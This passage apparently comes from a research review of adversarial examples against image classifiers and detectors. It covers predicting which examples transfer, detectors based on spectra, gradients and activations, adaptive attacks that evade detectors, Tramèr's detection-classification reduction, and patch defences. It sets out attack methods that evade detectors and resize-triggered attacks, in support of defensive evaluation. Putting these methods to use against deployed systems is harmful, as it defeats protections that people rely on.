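| ViT-B/16 | 21.4% | 79.1% | 92.5% | 97.4% |
| Swin-S | 19.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

The upper bound comes from ranking the examples with the target itself. It is 100% throughout this table except for the top 20% on Swin-S, where too few examples transfer to fill the group. The predicted ranking raises success on Swin-S from about 20% to near the upper bound, but only for the highest-ranked examples.

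These figures also show how well the ranking predicts transfer. Of the 1,000 examples, 214 fool ViT-B/16. The top 200 include 158 of these (74%) and 42 of the 786 that do not fool it (about 5%).

Simpler rankings did much worse. Levy and colleagues tried ranking examples by the surrogate model's confidence on the clean image, and by how much random noise changed that confidence. These methods produced a useful ranking for only 45 of 100 combinations of models and datasets, and only when the attacker used the single top-ranked example.

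Levy and colleagues also tested an attacker who must use one particular image but can choose among 27 perturbations of it. In many cases, picking the highest-ranked perturbation improved transfer only modestly. This fits Katzir and Elovici's finding that examples from the same image tend to behave alike, and it suggests that the ranking works largely by finding fragile images. Ranking the clean images with the same three extra surrogates would have shown how much the perturbation matters, but they don't report doing this.

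### Where the two positions are compatible

Katzir and Elovici consider an attacker who needs near certainty. They argue that someone trying to fool an airport's face recognition system would not accept even an 80% chance of success. Against ViT-B/16, the top fifth of examples succeeded 79% of the time, nearly four times the average rate. That fails their standard, but it would be very useful to an attacker who can tolerate some failures.

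Katzir and Elovici's measurements estimate expected transferability, since each is an average over 100 models. Such an estimate is useful only if the extra surrogates resemble the target. In their random-forest experiment, an example's success rate on the convolutional networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its success rate on the forests. Levy and colleagues found a similar weakness on a small set of traffic-sign images, and suspect that the surrogates' loss surfaces were poorly aligned.

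A defender could use probabilities, but both estimators require the true label. Using the defended model's prediction instead can reverse the score's meaning. Suppose an attack makes the defended model label a panda as a gibbon. If three other models also label it a gibbon with 90% confidence, the average probability they give to other labels is only 0.1, about the same as for a real gibbon. If they still classify it as a panda, that average is close to 1, so a high score now means that the attack did not transfer.

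### Examples that exploit one network's quirks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that there are two kinds of adversarial example. Some alter brittle patterns in the image that help predict its class and that other networks also learn. The rest, which they call "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

To separate the two, they train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one but with different random seeds, and average their output probabilities. The score for an altered image is

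score = JS(average output on clean image, average output on altered image) / typical JS

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 if they are identical. The typical JS is the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the class the attacker chose. A score near 1 means that the four networks see the two versions as being about as different as real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that they see almost no change.

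The table gives the share of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for a ResNet-50 trained in three ways. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss.

| ε | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
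| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network also changed the outputs of the other four, so detecting attacks and predicting transfer would give nearly the same answer for this group of networks. At 1/255, most successful attacks barely affected the other networks, so the two tasks would give very different answers.

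The overlap at 8/255 is narrower than it looks. The four networks differ from the attacked one only in their random seed, and networks with other designs may respond quite differently, as ViT did to attacks built on ResNet-50 in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. A score above 0.10 also doesn't mean the other networks changed their labels. Even with matching designs, 36.6% of successful examples against an adversarially trained network scored below 0.10 at 8/255. On SVHN, the figure for an ordinary ResNet-18 was 10.3%.

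Katzir and Elovici also used networks that differed only in their starting weights, but their CIFAR-10 examples fooled 36% of the targets on average. Most of the difference is probably due to the attacks. PGD at 8/255 can push an image well past the decision boundary, whereas their version of HopSkipJump stays close to it.

### Sharp minima and fragile labels

Crawford and colleagues also built examples that were meant not to transfer. They added a second term to the attack's loss so that the other four networks would still predict the original label. They then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training to these examples and to ordinary PGD examples, both made with a budget of 16/255.

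| Examples | Kept the attacker's label | Returned to the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Built not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

A defender can run this check without the clean image, by slightly altering the received image and seeing whether the predicted label changes. It would catch most of the examples built not to transfer but miss about 95% of the ordinary PGD examples, which are more dangerous to other models. The check might be more useful after another detector has flagged an input as attacked, because a stable label would then suggest that the attack will transfer. It isn't clear how well this would work on examples that happen not to transfer, since they may be less fragile than those designed not to.

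Another experiment supports the idea that transferable examples contain real information about the attacker's chosen class. Crawford and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the attacker's randomly chosen class instead of its true one. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 62.0% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Accuracy was 11.3% after training on examples built not to transfer, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

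They plotted the loss around different examples along two random directions in the input. The loss for the attacker's label had a narrow dip at the low-scoring example, but around the high-scoring example it curved about as gently as it does around a natural image. These plots show individual examples, and the paper doesn't report the average sharpness for each group.

The results for sharpness-aware minimisation cover many more images but are less direct, because the method reduces sharpness with respect to the network's weights, while the plots concern sharpness with respect to the pixels. At 3/255, the method reduced the share of low-scoring examples from 39.6% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN.

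If the pattern holds generally, a flat loss surface around an input is a poor sign of attack, because the examples most likely to transfer would be those whose surroundings most resemble a clean image's. Detectors that flag large gradients similarly struggle with inputs that the model misclassifies confidently.

### A probe that works for models but not for images

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) use a related measure of local smoothness to choose an attack's settings. They study input diversity, a common technique that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step of an attack. On ImageNet, it raised the average transfer rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained.

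Their probe, local gradient consistency, measures whether the surrogate's input gradient keeps its direction when the image changes slightly:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the clean image.
2. Add random noise of at most 1/255 to each colour value, and compute the gradient again.
3. Take the cosine between the two gradients.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, five times in all, and average the cosines.

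Ordinary ImageNet surrogates scored between 0.36 and 0.90, and most adversarially trained ones scored 0.98 or more. Jiang and Chen's rule switches off input diversity for surrogates that score above 0.92. They tested the rule on seven surrogates they hadn't used to develop it, fixing their predictions before the attacks, and correctly predicted the direction of the effect for all seven.

The same rule failed when applied to each image separately. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, whose average scores were closest to the threshold, it switched input diversity off on 61.7% and 42.7% of images, respectively. This lowered their transfer rates by 7.4 and 6.4 percentage points compared with leaving it on for every image. Even for whole models, the probe was right in 21 of 27 cases, the same as a prediction based only on how the surrogate had been trained.

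The probe is used to choose whether to apply input diversity, not to predict whether an image will transfer, so its failure on single images is only indirect evidence about transfer prediction. In a more informative experiment, they measured how input diversity affected the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients at the clean image, then tested whether this effect could identify the images whose outcome input diversity changed. It couldn't for any of eight pairs of models. Measurements taken along all ten steps of the attack did better. The best used the target's margin and had a median correlation of 0.34 with the change in outcome, which explains about 12% of the variation. A defender can't make these measurements because it sees only the final image.

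### Disagreement between two models

In *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) suggest replacing one classifier with two that agree on ordinary images but have different weaknesses. A detector then flags an input if their outputs differ by more than a threshold. It needs neither the true label nor the clean image.

The training penalty on gradient alignment, described earlier, gives the models these different weaknesses. When the two models' gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one gradient has almost no effect on the other model, but an attacker can still lower both models' confidence by stepping along the average of the two. If the gradients have equal length, this raises the required ℓ2 length of the perturbation by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, because the average of two perpendicular gradients is shorter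 than either one. Adam and colleagues say that the required perturbation doubles, which overstates the increase in this case.

Adam and colleagues therefore try to make the gradients point in opposite directions. To first order, any small change that lowers one model's confidence in the true class then raises the other's, so a single small step can't fool both. This argument doesn't apply to attacks that take many steps or move far enough for the gradients to change. Adam and colleagues also found it hard to train models to have exactly opposite gradients. The method may also cause false alarms, since harmless variation in an image could push the two models' outputs apart in the same way.

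Disagreement between the models is direct evidence that an attack on one hasn't produced the same wrong label in the other. But like the detector with a wavelet-based second classifier, this one can miss the most transferable examples, which give both models the same wrong label. Examples that give the models different wrong labels still cause a disagreement. In Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 test, the average example fooled 36% of the targets, but only 23% of the targets chose the same wrong label as the surrogate. A detector that compared the surrogate's label with one target's would therefore have found a difference roughly 77% of the time. They didn't report how often the networks disagreed on clean images, so we don't know the false-positive rate.

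### Testing a detector on transfer

A direct test would use transfer itself as the label. The designer would first have to decide whose models matter. A defender may want to know whether an input has fooled its own model, or whether an attack seen on one system is likely to work on others. The second question is closer to expected transferability and could use the following design:

1. Build adversarial examples on several surrogates, using different attacks and budgets.
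2. Run each example through several target models, leaving out any target that misclassifies the clean original.
3. Record each target's result separately, along with the share of targets fooled.
4. Compute features from the received image and the defender's own models only. These could include gradient size, Fisher eigenvalues, the energy in each frequency band, label stability under small changes, and disagreement between models.
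5. Train the detector on some source images, attacks and targets, and test it on others.

The training and test sets must not share source images. Examples made from the same image have similar transfer rates, so a detector trained on one of them could do well on the rest just by recognising the image. The test should also use whole families of targets and attacks that were left out of training. For example, a detector trained on results from convolutional networks should be tested on results from vision transformers, and a detector trained on PGD should be tested on low-frequency attacks and attacks that search for flat regions.

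The main score should be the AUC for separating attacked images that transfer from attacked images that don't. If clean images count as non-transferring, an ordinary attack detector could score well without predicting transfer. Mixing perturbation budgets in the test can have the same effect, because larger perturbations tend to transfer more and are easier to detect. Reporting results separately for each attack and budget would avoid this. Running the detector on the clean originals would also show whether its features respond to the perturbation or only to fragile images.

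The share of correct alarms would still depend on the target model. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the examples that transfer and 10% of those that don't. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the basic iterative method's transfer rate was 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on ViT. At those rates, about 80% of the detector's alarms would be correct for VGG-16, but only about 36% for ViT.

None of the studies described so far ran this test. Levy and colleagues come closest. They score individual examples and check them against held-out targets, but their score uses the true label and they don't train a detector. Detectors such as SpectralDefense and FeatureLens use only the received image, but their labels record whether someone attacked it. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test that combines the two approaches. Levy and colleagues have released their code, so a first version could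 reproduce their examples and compare existing detectors' scores with the transfer results.

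## Unseen attacks, changed models and attackers who know the detector

A detector can stop working even when no one is trying to evade it, because its owner replaces the network it protects or attackers use a method that wasn't used to develop it. Attacks designed to evade the detector are a harder test, and few of the detectors described so far have been tested against strong ones.

### Moving a detector to another network

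Detectors that use gradients or inner layers depend on one particular network. If the owner upgrades that network, the detector receives values unlike those it was trained on. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested whether such a detector can be reused.

Their detector takes the activations at four stages of the classifier and converts each into a list of 128 numbers. A small network then scores the image using the four lists and the similarities between them. To move the detector to a new classifier, they freeze this scoring network and train only new conversions for the new classifier's layers. Each conversion includes a small correction based on what the old classifier computes for the same image, so the old classifier must run alongside the new one.

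The experiments compared GraphRectify with reusing the old detector unchanged and with training a new one from scratch. They covered CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and between 1% and 100% of the training data. The table gives average AUCs.

| Change of network | Reused unchanged | Trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
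| ResNet34 to ResNet18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The unchanged detector did worse than guessing, which means it tended to rate attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' inner layers. But every attack in the final tests was also designed to lower the detector's score, and that alone could push the AUC below 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a new network from that of an attacker who knows the detector.

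GraphRectify's average lead over training from scratch comes from SVHN, where its AUC was 0.938, compared with 0.819 for training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, GraphRectify scored 0.915 and training from scratch 0.897. Training from scratch was better on average on STL-10 (0.803 compared with 0.776) and better overall when only 1% of the data was available (0.789 compared with 0.764).

The detectors trained from scratch may also have had too little training. On CIFAR-10, each was trained on at most 12,800 clean images, counting repeats, although the full training set had 42,000. Their AUC was 0.910 with 5% of the data and 0.888 with all of it, so a lack of data did not limit their performance. GraphRectify had an advantage because its scoring network was already trained.

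Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. With a threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify labelled 70.8% of images correctly, so a defender who moved it to a new network would probably have to reset the threshold.

### Transferred attacks on charging data

In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues tested detectors on transferred attacks, including some that were not in the detectors' training data. They used records from electric-vehicle charging stations instead of images. Each record has six features, such as the energy consumed, the fee and the length of the session. An anomaly model flags records that may indicate faults, electricity theft or data leaks. The original data contained only normal sessions, so earlier researchers had created anomalies by randomly altering 20%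 of the records.

Meskini and colleagues tested an attacker who had the data but not the anomaly models. They built adversarial examples on a small neural network, changing only the continuous features and keeping them within valid ranges. They then sent these records to six anomaly models. The table shows the share of anomalies each model still caught when the attacker used PGD.

| Anomaly model | No attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.91 |
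|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1% | 83.6% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| LightGBM | 89.2% | 81.3% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 49.9% |
| XGBoost | 90.8% | 83.4% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 92.7% | 89.0% | 79.0% | 61.8% |
| Deep neural network | 72.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 49.7% |

The first four models, which combine decision trees, lost more at ε = 0.31 than either neural network, even though the surrogate was a neural network. Having a design similar to the surrogate's therefore didn't make a target more vulnerable here.

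Meskini and colleagues then tested several detectors for the altered records. They also ran the experiment on sensor readings from a testbed that imitates a clean room for making computer chips. The next table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Charging data | Clean-room data |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained on attacks | 0.93–0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, trained on attacks | 0.85–0.92 | 0.62–0.66 |
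| Isolation forest, trained on clean data | 0.33–0.34 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Reconstruction by a generative network | 0.35–0.36 | 0.28 |
| Rounding, smoothing or binning the input (best case) | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Consistency with the training data (best case) | 0.47 | 0.64 |

On the charging data, only the detectors trained on attacks worked well. The pattern was less clear on the clean-room data, where the best input transformation beat the neural network trained on attacks.

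CatBoost also detected attacks missing from its training data. After training on PGD and a translation-invariant attack, it had an F1 score of 0.93 on the momentum attack and 0.95 on an attack that uses input diversity. These four attacks are similar, since all take repeated steps along a surrogate's gradient. Meskini and colleagues acknowledge that they left out attacks that don't use gradients. Those would have been a better test of how well the detector generalizes to new attacks.

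As with the image detectors, these scores measure how well the detector recognizes attacks, not how well it predicts which ones will transfer. At ε = 0.31, the input-diversity attack reduced the share of anomalies that the CatBoost anomaly model caught only from 92.1% to 87.7%, so most of its attempts at evasion failed. The attack detector still flagged this attack's records slightly more reliably than those of the other attacks.

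### What an adaptive evaluation requires

None of the attackers in the charging study knew about the detector. An attacker who does needs the same image to fool the classifier and get past the detector, so an evaluation has to count the images that do both. If an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images and gets past the detector on 50%, the share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

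The count also requires a fixed false-positive rate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, by Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), reports the share of attacks that produce the attacker's chosen label and pass the detector when its threshold flags 5% of clean images. It also reports the share at 50%, where the system would reject half of its legitimate inputs. An AUC is less informative because it averages over every threshold, including many that no defender would use.

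A detector that an attacker can defeat may still be useful if it forces the attacker to make larger, more visible changes. The evaluation should therefore compare the size of the perturbation needed to defeat the classifier alone with the size needed to defeat both the classifier and the detector, as Finlay and colleagues did for their gradient threshold. If the two sizes are about equal, the detector adds little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

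These figures depend on how well the attack was designed. Attackers usually optimize a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that such an attack can use up its perturbation budget making an image look even more normal to a detector that already passes it, while the classifier still gives the right label. The attack then fails even if some image within the budget would fool both. A low success rate may therefore be due to a badly chosen weight rather than a strong detector.

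GraphRectify's tests may have had the opposite imbalance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the two goals equal weight throughout. A single FGSM step reduced the detector's AUC to 0.836, but an attack with 100 steps left it at 0.912. More steps should normally make an attack stronger, so the extra steps may have mainly made the classifier's mistakes more extreme. FGSM probably also failed to fool the classifier on more images, so the two results are not fully comparable. Even so, 0.877 may overstate how well GraphRectify would do against a better-tuned attack.

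### Results for published detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they tested, using losses written for each one. Some of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacks. Others checked for unusual principal components, compared inputs statistically with clean data, or measured how the output changed under blurring or random changes to the network. Some detectors required larger perturbations to defeat, but results on MNIST often didn't carry over to CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on weren't intrinsic to adversarial examples.

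Researchers later began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences whose designers had tried this, including several detectors, and circumvented all of them. The result shows that designers can miss serious weaknesses even when they run adaptive tests. It doesn't measure what share of all published defences would fail, because the thirteen were chosen as instructive examples. No single strategy worked against every defence, so a standard set of attacks can't replace one designed for the detector in question.

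Bryniarski and colleagues tested four more detectors, none of which anyone had previously broken:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, then looks for the activations they produce.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the activations of the first.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the wavelet-based method by Tian, Zhou and colleagues described earlier.
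- The SPAM detector borrows image statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

For all four, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC to below 0.5. They used targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

The honeypot results show that testing a detector only against a simple attack can be misleading. This detector had an AUC of 0.994 against ordinary FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5% with ε = 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded every time under the same limits. The detector would be useless against this attacker even at a false-positive rate of 50%, where they report a success rate of 93% in their results table but above 99.9% in their text.

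Of the four detectors, one uses hidden activations, one uses wavelets and one uses image statistics, so none of these kinds of signal is enough by itself to protect a detector from an adaptive attack. The four don't include the gradient-size and Fourier detectors. For gradient size, the main evidence is still the tests run by the detectors' own designers.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

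In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) gives a theoretical reason to doubt claims of robust detection. He proves that anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size ε could, in principle, build a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

The original classifier and its detector together form one system that either returns a label or rejects the image. Suppose this system gives the correct label y to a clean image x, and never accepts an image within distance ε of x with a wrong label. We can use it to build a new classifier that never rejects anything. When the new classifier receives an image z, it searches the images within ε/2 of z until it finds one that the original system accepts, then returns the label the system gave that image.

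The new classifier is correct for any perturbation of x up to ε/2:

1. The attacker moves x to z, a distance of at most ε/2.
2. The search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the original system accepts it.
3. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, so it is at most ε from x.
4. The original system never accepts an image that close to x with a wrong label, so the returned label must be y.

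The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It doesn't give us a practical classifier, because searching every image near z would take far too long. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, again by an impractical search.

### Using the reduction to check a claim

The reduction lets us translate a claim about detection into a claim about classification, which is easier to judge because researchers have spent years trying to build robust classifiers. If a detector's reported results held against every possible attack within ε, they would imply that

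accuracy under attack at ε/2 ≥ clean accuracy − false-positive rate − undetected attacks

where "undetected attacks" means the share of images for which the attacker can find a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector. If the implied accuracy is far above that of the best known robust classifiers, the likely explanation is that the evaluation missed a successful attack. Tramèr applied this test to thirteen published detectors. In eleven cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art.

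AdvCheck, the detector based on gradients at a hidden layer, caught at least 92.9% of adversarial examples and passed at least 95% of clean images, in tests that included ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3. If these rates held for every attack with perturbations up to 0.3, the implied accuracy at half that size (ε = 0.15) would be at least 100 − 5 − 7.1 = 87.9% among images that the network normally gets right. A perturbation of 0.15 can change each colour value by up to 38 levels out of 255. Researchers usually test robust ImageNet classifiers at 4 levels, and even the best make many mistakes there. AdvCheck's detection rates therefore can't reasonably be read as a guarantee against all attacks of size 0.3.

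A claim can pass this check and still be wrong. The honeypot defence's classifier had a clean accuracy of 87%, and the reported attack success rate was 2% at a false-positive rate of 5%. If we treat that 2% as covering every attack, the implied accuracy is about 80% at ε = 0.005, which is little more than one level out of 255. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers can achieve this, so the reduction would not have cast doubt on the claim, even though the adaptive attack succeeded.

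### When the attacker has only a surrogate

The reduction assumes that the detector withstands every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker finds it. A detector might fail that standard but still stop most attackers who can't access the target model or the detector's parameters. These attackers generally need both the misclassification and the evasion to transfer, since an attack fails if the detector flags the image, even when the target misclassifies it.

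How hard it is to evade a detector whose design is known depends on what the detector measures. If it uses only the image's spectrum, its score doesn't depend on the classifier it protects, so an attacker who knows the design can train a close copy without any access to the target classifier. A detector based on gradients or hidden layers computes its score from the target itself, so it may flag an image that passes a copy built around the attacker's surrogate model.

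GraphRectify provides some indirect support for this distinction, because its detector performed very badly when moved unchanged to another network. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured whether the detector's scores transferred, not whether evasions did. An attacker might also evade the detector unintentionally, for example if a highly transferable attack happens to land in a flat region of the target.

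Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, tested an attacker who had a surrogate model but no knowledge of the detector. Many systems resize or compress an image after inspecting it but before classifying it. The attacker exploits this with images that look normal at inspection and become adversarial when resized or compressed.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. After resizing and compression, the images fooled adversarially trained and other robust models 96.3% of the time on average, 13.5 percentage points more than the best competing attack. Before this processing, the images were often harmless to models other than the surrogate too, though this effect transferred less reliably than the attack. Ordinary models other than the surrogate still gave the correct label about 63% of the time, and adversarially trained models about 84%.

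Zou and colleagues also tested their images on one adversarial-example detector, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after another network reconstructs the image. About 89.2% passed, roughly four times the rate for the other attacks. They don't report what share both passed the detector and fooled the classifier, but it would be at least 85.5% if the 89.2% pass rate and the 96.3% success rate applied to the same images and target.

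The attacker didn't need to know the detector in this case, because the detector examined a different version of the image from the one the classifier received. A defender can remove this advantage by running the detector on the same pixels as the classifier, after resizing and compression. That should remove most of what hid the perturbation, but the perturbation that remains is mainly low-frequency, which should be the hardest kind for spectral detectors to pick up.

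A spectral detector might do better before the processing, because Zou and colleagues found that their disguised images had more high-frequency content than clean ones. One of their examples passed a Fourier-based check for a different image-scaling attack, but they didn't test detectors like SpectralDefense or any detector based on gradients. Their results show that evasion can transfer to an unknown detector, but not how often it would for the signals considered here.

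### Wavelet masking with adversarial training

The most encouraging adaptive results for frequency features come from a defence that doesn't reject inputs. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, protect models that locate people in images. The attacker wears or holds a printed pattern designed to make the model miss them. Unlike most of the perturbations discussed so far, these patterns are visible and can change pixels by large amounts.

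Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, applies a wavelet transform at several scales, blurs any region with unusually strong detail, then passes the image to an adversarially trained model. The table gives average precision, a score that falls when the model misses people or reports people who aren't there. The attacker always knew the full defence. The first two attacks use patches, the next two use patterned clothing, and NumbOD uses perturbations too small to notice.

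| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | NumbOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Wavelet masking | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 93.3% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% | 93.2% |

Against the patch and clothing attacks, the combination averaged 68.7%, 21.7 percentage points above the best earlier defence with the same adversarially trained model. Precision on clean images stayed at about 96%, but running the model at several scales raised the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image.

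For AdvPatch, Zhang and colleagues tried three attacks on the defence. The first followed the gradient through the whole system, the second also penalised strong wavelet detail, and the third limited the pattern's contrast so that the mask wouldn't detect it. With masking alone, the low-contrast attack was the most effective and reduced precision to 58.8%. Adding adversarial training raised precision under that attack to 92.7%. The attack that penalised wavelet detail was then the most effective, with precision at 88.0%.

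The two parts complement each other. Strong detail triggers the mask, while adversarial training helps the model withstand weak perturbations. Zhang and colleagues prove that small pixel changes produce little wavelet detail. They also argue the converse, that any pattern with little wavelet detail must be a small pixel change, but this does not follow from their proof. A large area of uniform colour has no detail inside it, however different it is from the original. There could therefore be strong patterns that neither part handles well, although the edges of such areas may still trigger the mask.

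When Zhang and colleagues replaced the wavelets with a Fourier or cosine transform, precision on AdvPatch fell to about 55%, no better than adversarial training alone. They attribute the wavelets' advantage to their ability to locate the unusual detail.

The gain also varied between models. On YOLOv8, another model for locating objects, the combination averaged 57.8%. This was 4.7 points above the best earlier defence in Zhang and colleagues' results, a masking method that reached 53.1% with adversarial training. They describe the gain over earlier defences as 10.2 points, but that is the margin over adversarial training alone.

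For small perturbations, adding the masking to adversarial training made almost no difference. Precision was 93.3% without masking and 93.2% with it under NumbOD, and 94.4% and 94.7% under the other imperceptible attack tested. The evidence that wavelet features withstand adaptive attacks therefore covers only visible patterns, and the team that designed the defence also designed those attacks.
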